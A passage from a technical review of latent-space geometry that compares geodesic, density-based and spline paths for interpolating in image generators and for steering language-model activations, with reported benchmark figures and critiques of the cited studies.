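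The correlations are high even for models whose paths run almost straight across the ring, because points farther apart along a circle are also farther apart in a straight line. A metric can therefore give useful distances, as in the clustering test, and still produce the wrong path.

Density metrics keep paths near the data more directly than a decoder's uncertainty does, by assigning greater length to steps where data are rare. *(Deep) Generative Geodesics* (Kim, Puthawala et al., 2024) defines one that needs no Jacobian.

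### Surprisingly flat surfaces

Shao and colleagues also looked for curvature in VAEs trained on real photographs, using CelebA faces and SVHN street photographs of house numbers, with 32 latent dimensions for each. Geodesics were again shorter than decoded straight lines, but by much less than on the saddle, and the images along the two paths looked alike.

They then checked how well each kind of distance grouped similar images. Their score is the share of the total squared distance that lies between groups rather than within them. For faces grouped by hair colour and whether the mouth was open, the score was 0.778 with geodesic distances and 0.764 with straight-line distances. For house numbers grouped by digit, the scores were 0.9025 and 0.9021.

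Another of their tests bears directly on concept vectors. They found the geodesic from an average blond face with a closed mouth to one with an open mouth. They then carried its starting direction along the surface to a new face, turning it only as much as needed to keep it tangent to the surface, and followed a geodesic of the same length from there. The result looked much like what they got by simply adding the difference between the two averages to the new face.

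A surface can bend and still be flat in the mathematical sense. A rolled-up sheet of paper is flat because rolling it leaves all distances along the paper unchanged. Even on a flat surface, straight latent lines may not be geodesics, because the latent coordinates may be distorted. For example, a decoder that uses its two latent coordinates as a radius and an angle produces a flat plane but turns most straight latent lines into spirals. Comparing path lengths directly is therefore more relevant to interpolation than measuring curvature.

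Hauberg thinks the flatness is most likely an artifact. Shao and colleagues used only the decoder's mean, and a smooth mean function makes the regions between data points look flat whether or not the data have holes there. This is a serious objection to concluding that the data are flat. However, Hauberg tested it on the ring and did not repeat the measurements on CelebA or SVHN. The objection also doesn't overturn the narrower finding that, for this VAE, straight lines come close to minimising the change in the decoded image. Shao and colleagues limit their result to one design and two datasets.

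### When a geodesic is worth computing

A straight interpolation decodes each picture once, while finding a geodesic takes many rounds of adjustment, each of which requires decoding every point on the path and multiplying by a Jacobian. For the VAE of Shao and colleagues, using a geodesic changed the pictures very little. A geodesic is more useful when the decoded straight path is uneven or much longer than it needs to be. A quick first check is to decode the straight path and measure each step. No path can be shorter than the distance between the two decoded endpoints, so if the decoded straight path is nearly that short, a geodesic can't be much shorter. For photographs, this limit is usually far too low to show whether a geodesic would help, because a path that short would simply fade one picture into the other.

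The calculation requires much more computation in diffusion models. *Isometric Representation Learning for Disentangled Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that the Jacobian has to cover the whole chain of denoising steps, typically about 100, at every point on the path, and proposes training a latent space that needs less correction.

Pullback geodesics wouldn't be useful for diffusion models even if computing them took no time. *The Spacetime of Diffusion Models* (Karczewski, Heinonen and colleagues, 2025) proves that pullback geodesics in the starting noise of a deterministic sampler always decode to straight lines in pixel space, so the first image simply fades into the second. The noise has as many entries as the image, and the sampler matches every possible image with exactly one noise vector. The output surface is therefore the entire pixel space, including images that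 are just two pictures superimposed, so staying on it doesn't guarantee realistic images.

A similar guarantee for a language model would be equally uninformative, because the later layers turn any activation, however unnatural, into a valid set of next-token probabilities.

Karczewski and colleagues propose a different geometry, in which a step is longer the more it changes the distribution of clean images that could lie behind a noisy one. The shortest path between two images adds just enough noise to erase what is specific to the first, then removes noise to bring in what is specific to the second. Luo and colleagues similarly add and then remove noise to repair steered activations. Path length in this geometry had almost no correlation (−0.07) with a standard measure of how different two images look to people, so images joined by a short path do not necessarily look alike.

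The method worked better on molecules, where researchers want to know the intermediate states. For alanine dipeptide, a small test molecule, the aim was to get from one stable shape to another without passing through high-energy shapes. The peak energy along the new paths averaged 37.4, close to the theoretical minimum of 36.4. The best conventional method reached 42.5 and needed 1.29 billion energy calculations, while the new method needed 32 million, including those for its training data.

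### Training a straighter latent space

Researchers can train the generator so that straight paths work better, instead of computing a curved path for every pair of images. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced StyleGAN, which has two latent spaces. An eight-layer network converts a vector z, drawn from the usual Gaussian prior, into a second vector w, which controls the image. Both vectors have 512 entries.

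The second space removes a constraint that the prior imposes. Suppose the training photographs include no long-haired men. In the first space, every region the prior can reach has to produce a plausible image, so the generator must bend the directions for sex and hair length until the missing combination disappears. In the second space, the vectors w don't have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can leave a gap where the combination is missing and keep the two directions straight.

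To measure the effect, Karras and colleagues choose a random point on a path between two latent vectors, take a tiny step along the path, and compare the two images. They use differences in the features of an image classifier, tuned to match human judgements of similarity, instead of pixel differences. Averaging over 100,000 steps gives the "perceptual path length". Because it squares the differences, it is closer to the energy of a path than to its length. They used slerp in the first space and lerp in the second:

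| Generator trained on faces | Space | Anywhere on the path | At the endpoints only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | First | 412 | 415 |
| Conventional with mapping network | First | 896 | 902 |
| Conventional with mapping network | Second | 325 | 212 |
| StyleGAN | Second | 234 | 196 |

Adding the mapping network to the conventional generator made the second space smoother than the original latent space but the first space much rougher. The mapping network doesn't account for all of StyleGAN's smoothness, however. An early StyleGAN without separate noise inputs for fine details, such as the placement of hairs, scored 446 in its second space, worse than the conventional generator.

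The images also change faster in the middle of straight paths than at their ends. Karras and colleagues suggest that such a path can cross regions that the mapping network never produces and the generator renders badly. Straightening the space has thus brought back White's problem in another form. But moving towards the average w seems safe, because every face turns into the same average face without visible faults. Continuing past the average produces a kind of opposite face, often with a different age, viewpoint or sex.

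Karras, Laine and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, added a penalty to the training objective that straightens the second space directly:

E[(‖Jᵀy‖ − a)²],

where J is the generator's Jacobian at w, y is an image of random Gaussian noise, and a is a running average of ‖Jᵀy‖. In high dimensions the penalty is smallest when JᵀJ = c²I for some constant c at every point. A step v then changes the image by c‖v‖ in any direction, so the decoded length of a path is c times its latent length, and straight lines are geodesics.

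Training only approaches this ideal. On faces, the penalty reduced perceptual path length from 158 to 123 and barely changed image quality, with FID going from 4.38 to 4.34. On photographs of cars, path length fell from 982 to 651, but FID worsened from 2.83 to 3.43. Forcing varied images into an evenly spaced latent space can therefore reduce their quality.

Karras and colleagues also noticed that images tended to look good in smooth regions and broken in regions of rapid change. They suspect that training stretches the regions that yield good images and squeezes the bad ones into small areas. A geodesic would tend to avoid those areas because the rapid change makes paths through them long. In Hauberg's ring, the bad region is smooth, so paths through it are short and geodesics under the same metric enter it. Whether a pullback metric steers paths away from bad outputs therefore depends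 on how quickly the particular generator's output changes there.

### Geometry from internal activations

The image research most similar to steering uses the activations inside a diffusion model. Many diffusion models remove noise with a U-Net, a network that compresses the noisy image into a small set of activations, the bottleneck, and then expands it again. *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Park, Kwon and colleagues, 2023) applies the pullback metric to the first half of this network. If x is the noisy image, h the bottleneck activation, and J the Jacobian of h with respect to x, a small change v in the image has the squared length vᵀJᵀJv. This length measures how much v changes the activation, whereas a decoder's metric measures the change in the finished picture.

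Park and colleagues search for the directions v that change h most for their size, rather than computing geodesics. They then move the noisy image x in one of those directions at a single denoising step. This yields recognisable edits without any labels. Early in generation, the directions change broad features such as age or species, and later they change details such as facial expression. Adding v directly sometimes gave noisy pictures, so they ran the network on x and on x + v and added a multiple of the difference between its two outputs, which gave cleaner ones.

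A direction found for one image doesn't always work for another. It can be adapted by converting it into a change in the activation h, projecting that change onto the directions available at the second image's activation, and converting it back. This worked well at the start of generation but poorly after about 40% of the denoising schedule. In pairwise comparisons of 15 images, the main directions also diverged as generation went on. Steering with a fixed vector assumes that one direction suits every input, and in this image model that assumption holds only early in generation.

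Some of the faults also occur with concept vectors. Adding a beard to a woman's face also made the face male, which Park and colleagues attribute to the small number of bearded women in the training data. Some directions in Stable Diffusion changed the picture abruptly.

The comparison with steering is limited because Park and colleagues edit the noisy image and use the activations only to measure the edit. The U-Net then computes h from the edited image, so h is always an activation that some input produces. Steering changes the activation directly, so the result may be one that no text would produce.

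Park and colleagues also assume that straight-line distance is meaningful in the bottleneck. They take this from earlier work on U-Nets rather than measuring it, and they leave open whether it holds for transformers. *Stylization as Geodesic Navigation on Diffusion Manifolds* (2026) uses U-Net features in a similar way to compute whole paths between latent vectors. The paper states that every small change in the latent vector must change the features, since otherwise some movements would have zero distance. The normalised input of a transformer block fails this condition because it does not change when only an activation's length changes. A metric pulled back from that input would therefore assign zero distance to changes in length.

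## Density as a guide to where a path should go

A pullback geodesic can cross a region where the generator makes bad pictures, as long as the pictures change slowly there. A density metric discourages this by making steps longer wherever data are rare. Some steering methods similarly estimate where natural activations lie and move steered ones back there. However, any method that seeks high density can run into problems because the region of highest density may contain almost no samples, as with the Gaussian prior.

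### How a density metric works

One simple density metric divides the length of each step by the probability density p at that point. The length of a path γ is then

L(γ) = ∫₀¹ ‖γ′(t)‖ / p(γ(t)) dt.

A metric inversely proportional to density gives a step ten times the weight where the density is ten times lower. The weight is the same in every direction, so the metric needs only one number per point instead of a Jacobian. Arvanitidis, Georgiev and Schölkopf (2021), in *A prior-based approximate latent Riemannian metric*, proposed a metric of this kind for VAEs as a substitute for the decoder's pullback metric that needs less computation. They used a network to reshape the Gaussian prior to fit the encoded data, and made the metric inversely proportional to the resulting density.

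A diffusion model doesn't output p, but it does learn the score, ∇log p, which is the direction in which the log density rises fastest. The noise that the model predicts is proportional to the score of the noised data, with the sign reversed. The score is enough to find a geodesic, because a geodesic travelled at constant speed satisfies

γ″ = −‖γ′‖² · (∇log p)⊥,

where (∇log p)⊥ is the part of the score at right angles to the path. Integrating the score along a path also gives the difference in log density between its ends.

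### The shortest path through a Gaussian

The standard Gaussian is a good test case because its density has an exact formula. Weighting by inverse density multiplies the length of a step at distance r from the origin by e^(r²/2), up to a constant. In 100 dimensions, typical samples lie at a distance of about 10. A step at distance 9 has about 1/13,000 the weighted length of an equal step at distance 10, so a path can greatly reduce its weighted length by moving inwards.

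The table compares three paths between two perpendicular vectors of length 10. Path lengths are scaled so that moving a distance of 1 while staying 10 from the origin counts as 1.

| Path | Closest approach to the origin | Length under the density metric |
|---|---|---|
| Slerp | 10 | 15.7 |
| Lerp | 7.1 | 0.29 |
| Straight to the origin, then straight out | 0 | 0.20 |

The true geodesic rounds off the corner of the third path but still comes within a distance of 1 of the origin. It bends towards the origin, while slerp's arc bulges away from it. Slerp is by far the longest of the three paths, and lerp, the path White wanted to replace, is close to the shortest.

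Slerp and the density geodesic are both supposed to keep a path on the manifold, but they produce different paths because the Gaussian's most probable point is unlike any sample. The geodesic goes where the density is highest, while slerp stays where the samples are.

### Density geodesics in Stable Diffusion

Yu, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Probability Density Geodesics in Image Diffusion Latent Space*, applied the metric to photographs, using Stable Diffusion 2.1 with latent vectors of 16,384 entries. Their procedure is:

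1. Run the sampler backwards on both photographs until they are 60% of the way to pure noise.
2. Connect the two noisy vectors with an arc, as in slerp.
3. Estimate the score at a few points on the path, and move each point in the direction that shortens the path under the density metric.
4. Scale each point back to its previous length.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 400 rounds, gradually increasing the number of points from 1 to 15, then denoise the path into pictures.

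The method works with noisy vectors because a diffusion model estimates the score poorly where it saw little training data, and noise spreads the data into those regions. Step 4 keeps the path near the sphere, where the estimates are more reliable. It also stops the path from moving towards the origin, so density only influences the choice among points of the right length. On a standard Gaussian, where all points on the sphere have the same density, this procedure would return slerp.

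Yu and colleagues compared the finished geodesic with the arc from step 2. In the table, unevenness is the standard deviation of the perceptual difference between neighbouring pictures. Lower is better for both measures.

| Image pairs | FID, arc | FID, geodesic | Unevenness, arc | Unevenness, geodesic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and faces | 24.7 | 33.9 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| Animated and morphing objects | 37.9 | 46.5 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
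| Pictures from the web | 112.8 | 134.7 | 0.053 | 0.026 |

The geodesic made the transitions much more even but gave a worse FID on all three sets. Another measure of image quality improved slightly, and Yu and colleagues warn that FID is unreliable for so few images. The method also worked poorly for large camera movements and very different images. Yu and colleagues suspect that the optimisation gets stuck near the initial arc, which also works poorly in those cases.

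Loss of texture may explain part of the worse FID. When *Be Tangential to Manifold* re-tested these geodesics, they over-smoothed the images, flattening the ripples on water, for example. Earlier work on density would predict this. *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists* (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihood and found blurry or cartoon-like ones, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring a real photograph of a face always raised its likelihood, and more blur raised it further. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) reports the same pattern among ordinary samples, where denser images tend to be smooth and less dense ones richly detailed. Images with extremely low density, however, are broken.

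As with the Gaussian, the most probable point can be unlike a typical sample. An image of a perfectly smooth lake can be more probable than an image with any particular pattern of ripples, even if nearly every photograph of a lake shows ripples. Scaling vectors back to the sphere doesn't prevent the smoothing, because it corrects only their length.

### Paths along which the score changes little

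*Image Interpolation with Score-based Riemannian Metrics of Diffusion Models* (Saito and Matsubara, 2025) uses the score without rewarding high density. Its metric is G = JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of the score, so a step is longer the more it changes the score. If the data lie near a thin sheet, the score near the sheet points back towards it. A step away from the sheet changes the score sharply, while a step along it changes the score very little. The shortest path therefore runs parallel to the sheet, and moving to a denser part of the sheet would not make it shorter.

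*Be Tangential to Manifold* develops the same metric. It finds the path with the chain-of-points method of Shao and colleagues, using the score in place of the decoded image.

Saito and Matsubara's first comparison used only four pairs of images. An automatic rating of realism gave their paths 0.716, slerp 0.704 and lerp 0.389, so almost all of the improvement over lerp was available from slerp. *Be Tangential to Manifold* reports larger tests:

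| Method | Density variation, toy data | FID, faces | FID, animals | Frame error, natural scenes | Frame error, people | Frame error, buildings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lerp | 0.161 | 95.7 | 119.6 | 0.590 | 0.379 | 0.377 |
| Slerp | 0.083 | 37.8 | 26.1 | 0.487 | 0.320 | 0.301 |
| Density metric | 0.107 | 36.0 | 25.8 | 0.334 | 0.184 | 0.229 |
| Score-Jacobian metric | 0.070 | 32.5 | 21.0 | 0.318 | 0.170 | 0.178 |

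The toy data form a letter C in two dimensions, and the first column shows how much the density varies along a path between two points on the C. The density geodesic moves into the densest part of the C and back out, so the density varies more along it than along the slerp path. The last three columns come from 103 video clips. Each method received the first and third of three consecutive frames, and the error is the perceptual difference between the midpoint it generated and the real second frame.

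The video test is the most convincing of these because it has a correct answer. The score-Jacobian metric beat the density metric on all three sets of clips, on perceptual and pixel-level measures.

The advantage over slerp is harder to interpret. Both geodesic methods also reproduced the endpoint photographs more accurately than lerp and slerp did, and the path between the endpoints cannot affect that accuracy. The geodesic methods probably did better because they tuned the text prompt to each photograph. This tuning may also explain some of their lead in the other columns.

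The score-Jacobian metric doesn't reproduce slerp on a standard Gaussian either. The score there is −z, which changes equally fast in every direction, so J is −I, G is the identity matrix, and the geodesic is a straight line. A Gaussian has no thin sheet for the path to follow. *Be Tangential to Manifold* applies the metric to partly noised photographs, which still have one, and starts the optimisation from slerp.

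### A diffusion model of activations

The diffusion model that Luo and colleagues fitted to language-model activations processes one token at a time. It trains on mixtures of an activation z₀ and Gaussian noise ε,

z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε, with t between 0 and 1.

The model learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following its predictions backwards from pure noise produces a new activation. This method requires no labels or known order, unlike the splines that Wurgaft and colleagues fit through weekday centroids.

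To correct a steered activation, Luo and colleagues start partway, as an image-editing method called SDEdit does to make unrealistic pictures look natural:

1. Add the steering vector to the activation.
2. Standardise each coordinate, using the mean and standard deviation of natural activations.
3. Mix the result half and half with Gaussian noise, which corresponds to t = 0.5.
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
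5. Undo the standardisation and put the vector back into the language model.

This procedure starts from fresh random noise, which a well-trained diffusion model turns into activations as varied as natural ones, so it doesn't seek the highest density as a density geodesic does. *Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (2025) instead moves activations by gradient ascent on the log-probability that a trained network assigns to desirable ones. With enough steps, gradient ascent could reach an activation as atypical as the origin of a Gaussian, though a few small steps may not go that far.

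Luo and colleagues first measured how much harm the correction does by itself. Applying it to unsteered activations in Llama 8B raised the model's prediction loss by 0.05, or about 5% in perplexity. Replacing the activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.20.

They then steered with 500 sparse autoencoder directions and with vectors for three personality traits, such as "evil". They varied the strength and had a language model grade the output for the concept and for fluency. At the same fluency, concept scores were higher with the correction. The correction therefore does more than weaken the steering, which would give the same trade-off as a smaller α.

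In tests that steered Llama 1B toward positive sentiment with a difference-of-means vector, the improvement also grew with the amount of computation used to train the diffusion model. So the benefit depends on what the diffusion model has learned about activations, and doesn't come just from adding noise.

The correction helps most when the steering vector is at least as long as the average activation, but at that strength the text is often already poor. In one comparison for the "evil" trait, text steered at strength 3 with the correction was as fluent as text steered at strength 2 without it, but both scored only 34 out of 100. Luo and colleagues point out that their model treats each token separately, so activations that are natural individually may not fit together. The model also receives only the noised activation, so it can lose some information about the text.

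### Whether correction removes the intended change

The diffusion model has no information about which part of a steered activation is the intended concept. A Gaussian example shows what could happen. Suppose that natural activations, after standardisation, have a standard deviation of s along some direction, and that steering pushes an activation in that direction. Mixing it half and half with noise and then denoising it leaves a share of the push equal to

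s / √(s² + 1).

The correction keeps 95% of the push if s is 3, 71% if s is 1, and only 10% if s is 0.1. It removes pushes in directions where natural activations hardly vary. This repairs unnatural activations, but it would also remove a concept that adds little variation because it rarely occurs. Real activations aren't Gaussian, so the actual shares will differ.

Hinjos and Urcelay (2026), in *Generative Latent Priors for Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models*, studied the side effects in ESM-2, a model that predicts missing amino acids in proteins. They steered three properties up and down with difference-of-means vectors, keeping the length of each activation fixed. In each of 30 rounds, the model replaced a random 10% of the amino acids. They measured the effect as the result of steering up minus the result of steering down, with 40 proteins in each direction. The table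 shows the effect on hydrophobicity, the tendency to repel water:

| Steering strength (share of average activation length) | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.064 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| 0.257 | 0.08 | 1.58 |
| 0.642 | 1.40 | 3.38 |

Far from removing the change, the correction made it much larger. The same happened with electric charge and instability.

But the correction also shifted hydrophobicity when there was no steering. Without correction, 30 rounds of replacement moved both groups of proteins towards the middle, raising hydrophobicity by 0.35 in those that started low and lowering it by 0.28 in those that started high. With correction, it rose by 1.15 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. In an experiment that only steered upwards, this shift would look like an effect of the steering vector. Running the correction with steering strength set to zero reveals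 the shift, and subtracting the result of steering downwards from the result of steering upwards cancels it. Both checks would be just as useful in language models.

In a second experiment, Hinjos and Urcelay increased individual sparse autoencoder features to produce particular protein structures. The correction raised the share of helices even before they increased the helix feature. But it reduced the share of beta strands at most of the strengths they tested, so in that case it did work against the intended change. A strand has to pair with distant parts of the protein, and they say this is hard to achieve by editing each position separately.

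The diffusion model's prediction error measured how natural the activations were. It was 0.869 for natural activations, 1.743 after the strongest steering and 0.944 after correction. The length of the activations never changed, so the change in direction alone made them unusual.

Prediction error is an imperfect measure of naturalness, though. The same model was used to correct the activations and to measure their error, and a low error doesn't guarantee that an activation is typical. For a perfect diffusion model of a standard Gaussian, the average error at the origin is half that of a typical sample, so the error can reveal activations that are too extreme but not ones that are too average. In this experiment, the corrected activations still had a slightly higher error than natural ones, so there is no sign that they were too average.

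The benefit didn't last through generation. When Hinjos and Urcelay ran the finished proteins through ESM-2 again, the corrected ones were no more natural than the uncorrected ones. They blame the repeated rewriting. In the most stable group of proteins, rewriting without steering or correction cut a predicted measure of folding quality from 0.65 to 0.29. Most language models don't rewrite earlier text, but their output becomes part of their later input, so a gain in naturalness at one activation may not last in them either.

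### Moving one distribution onto another

One can learn where the activations should end up, instead of steering first and repairing the result afterwards. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodriguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) does this with optimal transport, which Agustsson and colleagues used to restore an image generator's prior. Here the target is the distribution of activations with the desired property. The method treats each coordinate independently and fits a linear map from its source values to its target values.

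Suppose a coordinate has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 without the concept, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 with it. A difference-of-means vector adds 2 to every value. An activation at 1, one standard deviation above the source mean, moves to 3, which is two standard deviations above the target mean. The transport map is 2 + 0.5x, which sends 1 to 2.5, one standard deviation above the target mean. The strength runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full map), so users don't have to search for a suitable α.

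This fixes a problem that arises from adding a constant vector when the two groups have different spreads. The map is still wrong for an activation that already has the concept. For example, it would move a value of 2, the target average, to 3. Because the map treats coordinates independently, it can also give each one a natural value but produce an unnatural combination. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that the linear map and the independence assumption are simplifications. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes a successor, LinEAS, which learns its steering from just 32 samples using a loss that compares whole distributions.

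Flow matching can learn nonlinear maps that don't treat each coordinate separately. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow from the activations of verbose reasoning to those of concise reasoning. At first, a few extremely large activation values prevented the flow from learning anything useful and made the steered activations diverge. So although flow matching can in principle connect any two distributions, it may still fail on transformer activations because their scales are so uneven.

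*UniSteer* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) conditions the correction on the concept. Its flow model takes a written description, such as "Be helpful", along with the activation. The method runs the flow partway back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forwards again under a description of the desired one. The forward run therefore produces the intended change, whereas Luo and colleagues' correction has to preserve that change without any information about it.

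On Qwen 2.5 7B, this raised the average score for target personality traits from 5.1 to 81.8 out of 100, only slightly above the 80.7 that Panickssery and colleagues' addition method scored. On a test of fine-grained concepts, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.11 for addition. The trait scores leave out answers with a coherence score of 40 or less, so they don't show how often steering made the text incoherent. Shi and colleagues haven't tested long texts, conversations with several turns or complex reasoning.

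Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, obtained the best results on the benchmark of Wu and colleagues without estimating density at all. Their network takes an activation and a written concept and outputs a direction. They take a step in that direction, recompute it, and repeat, for three steps in total. They train the network on example answers that express the concept, and reward it for making those answers more probable. Nothing in the training requires the activations to look natural. The table shows scores out of 2 for new prompts about concepts in the training data:

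| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation transport, one layer | 0.144 | 0.270 |
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Jin and colleagues | 1.025 | 1.185 |

Matching distributions coordinate by coordinate did no better than adding a vector. The flow also scored higher than prompting on concepts it was not trained on, with 1.015 against 0.762 on the smaller model and 1.113 against 1.091 on the larger one.

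The method's paths are strongly curved. In a ten-step version, the early steps pointed in very different directions from the later ones, with cosines below 0.25. Jin and colleagues take this as evidence that common assumptions about the geometry of activations are incomplete. But the language model receives only the endpoint, so the curve may just reflect how the network computes that endpoint. On unseen concepts, a one-step version scored 0.837 on the smaller model, better than prompting. Three steps scored 1.015 and ten scored 1.020. Recomputing the direction at each step helps, but much of the advantage over a fixed vector comes from learning a separate displacement for each activation. The displacements of different tokens in the same text had an average cosine of only 0.29, whereas a fixed vector moves every token in the same direction.

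## Curved steering paths in language models

A steered language model receives only the activation where the path stops, so the path's curve matters most when the goal is to reach states between two endpoints. Days of the week are a convenient case because everyone agrees which days fall between Tuesday and Friday. Much of the work on curved steering starts with ordered concepts like this one, and there is less evidence for personality traits and longer texts.

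### Splines through days, months, letters and ages

Wurgaft and colleagues compress the layer-28 activations of Llama 3.1 8B to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. They then draw a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces, through the centroids. The spline is a closed loop for weekdays and months and an open curve for letters and ages. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they move along the spline at an even pace, passing the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday.

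They fit a second spline to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens combined. Taking the square root of every entry turns the ordinary distance between two lists into the Hellinger distance (up to a constant factor), a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The output spline runs through the average output for each correct answer.

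On the activation spline, probability passes from each day to the next in order. On the straight path, it jumps between days that aren't neighbours. The table shows how far the outputs stray from the output spline along each path:

| Task | Straight path | Spline | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 | 2.7 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 | 3.0 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 | 2.9 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 | 2.6 |

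On average, the spline reduces the distance by a factor of 2.8.

Wurgaft and colleagues also report that distances along the two splines agree closely, with correlations of 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for letters and ages. Straight-line distances between activations give lower correlations of 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages. The highest correlations are less impressive than they look because both splines visit the centroids in an order the experimenters supplied. The distance from age 20 to age 60, for example, is the sum of 40 short steps on either curve. If the steps along each curve are even roughly equal, the two sets of distances must correlate strongly.

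The method also works in two dimensions. In one experiment, the prompt is a random walk over a 5×5 grid whose points are arbitrary words, and the model predicts the next word. After enough steps, the activations form a curved sheet with the layout of the grid. Steering along one coordinate of the sheet changes the row and leaves the column mostly unchanged, while a straight path again jumps between the ends. The model can only have learned this grid from the prompt, so such shapes don't depend on associations from training data.

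The last experiment uses a small video model that predicts the next frame of a car climbing a hill. Along the straight path, the car is blurred or its position is ambiguous, while along the spline it moves smoothly uphill. These decoded frames are better evidence than the reported correlation of 0.99 between activation and output distances, which means little because the "output" is a set of probabilities that the experimenters compute from the distances between activations and centroids.

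### What the naturalness score rewards

The score in the table is the distance from the output to the nearest point on the output spline M, accumulated along the path:

E = ∫₀¹ d(γ(t), M) dt, with d(p, q) = −log Σ √(pᵢqᵢ).

Here γ(t) is the model's output at point t. The distance d is zero for identical distributions and grows as their overlap shrinks. Only the ratios between scores are easy to interpret. Taken literally, the score of 5.21 for ages would mean an overlap of about 0.5% with natural outputs, which doesn't fit the orderly transitions the spline produces. The printed values may be sums over points rather than averages.

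The score favors the spline path because that path passes through the centroids for Wednesday and Thursday, and the output spline passes through the average outputs of the same prompts. The two should therefore nearly agree at those points, even if they differ in between. The straight path has this advantage only at its ends. A harder test would leave Wednesday out of both fits and check whether the path still passes near it.

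Blends of neighbouring days also count as natural under the output spline. If natural outputs put all their probability on one day, an even split between Wednesday and Thursday lies close to the spline and scores about 0, while an even split between Tuesday and Friday scores −log √0.5 = 0.35. Some evidence suggests that weekdays are discrete states for the model, in which case it would normally produce neither split.

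A sudden jump adds almost nothing to the score, because a path that stays at Tuesday and switches to Friday between two neighbouring points is never far from the spline. The straight path's high score must therefore come from points where the output is a poor mixture. The score favours the spline when the two paths differ only in which days they blend, but near the middle of the straight path, unrelated tokens sometimes get more probability than any single day, which is a fault by any standard.

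### Three metrics and a test in reverse

Wurgaft and colleagues describe steering as a choice of Riemannian metric, with a different shortest path for each:

- **Flat:** G = I, which gives the straight line.
- **Density:** G = I / (αp(h) + β), where p(h) is proportional to the density of natural activations at h, and α and β are positive constants.
- **Output pullback:** G = JᵀgJ + εI, where J lists how fast each output probability changes with each entry of the activation, g is a metric on outputs, and ε is a small constant.

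They identify the spline with the density metric, but they choose the curve in advance, as slerp does, rather than computing shortest paths under the metric (density geodesics). This avoids the detour that a density geodesic makes to the densest point of a Gaussian. It also hides the condition under which a density geodesic would follow a circle. Going halfway round a circle is 1.57 times as far as going straight across, so the metric must lengthen steps through the middle enough to outweigh the extra distance. The constant β limits how much it can lengthen them.

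For the pullback, they run the experiment in reverse. They choose a path along the output spline and search for activations that make the model produce those outputs. If natural outputs require natural activations, the search should lead back to the activation spline. They score the match with R², which is 1 when the path found lies exactly on the spline path:

| Task | Path found from outputs | Straight path |
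|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The search had little freedom to find anything very different, because it covered only the first 32 of the 64 PCA dimensions, the directions in which natural activations for the task vary most. The score also ignores any departure outside the few directions in which the spline path extends. Within those limits, the outputs support a curve over a line, but the test can't show whether unnatural activations elsewhere in the 4,096 dimensions would produce the same outputs.

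### Steering an inferred average

*The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) studies a concept with a numerical scale. The experimenters gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely match that distribution, and the experimenters can read off the mean and standard deviation the model has inferred.

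With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means between 300 and 700 lie along a curve. Adding half of the difference between the centroids for 300 and 700 shifts a prediction centred on 300 to 500, as intended, but also makes it much wider. Moving along a spline through the centroids keeps the standard deviation close to 100.

Balancing the data removed the gender effect from White's smile vector, but it can't help here because both endpoints have the same standard deviation and the side effect appears only between them.

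Whether the wide predictions are off-manifold depends on the choice of manifold. They lie far from the curve for a standard deviation of 100, but the model also has ordinary activations for a mean of 500 with standard deviations up to 200. Its predictions can also become too wide without steering. When the numbers in a list switched abruptly from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the prediction stayed too wide for about 300 tokens. The straight path may lead to a similar state of uncertainty, which is a fault only because the goal was to change the mean alone.

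A short calculation suggests where the width comes from. Sarfati and colleagues steer at the last layer, after which only a normalisation and a linear map to log-probabilities remain. Leaving the normalisation aside, averaging two activations averages the log-probabilities of each number x. For two exact normal distributions this involves

½[(x − 300)² + (x − 700)²] = (x − 500)² + 200².

The last term is the same for every x, so the result is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original standard deviation of 100. If the predictions were exactly normal, straight steering could therefore work perfectly.

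The model's predictions are only approximately normal, and small errors in the tails are enough to distort the average. Suppose every number up to 999 always gets at least 1.8% of the peak probability. The far-off numbers then share only about 3% of the total, yet the averaged prediction has a standard deviation of about 235. If this is the cause, the bend in the curve reflects the probabilities the model gives to very unlikely numbers, and comparing ordinary predictions would hardly reveal it.

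Sarfati and colleagues also steered with linear probes trained to recognise each mean. Steering with the difference between the probe vectors for 700 and 300 again widened the prediction. Following a smooth sequence of probe vectors kept the width steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500.

### Learning the metric from outputs

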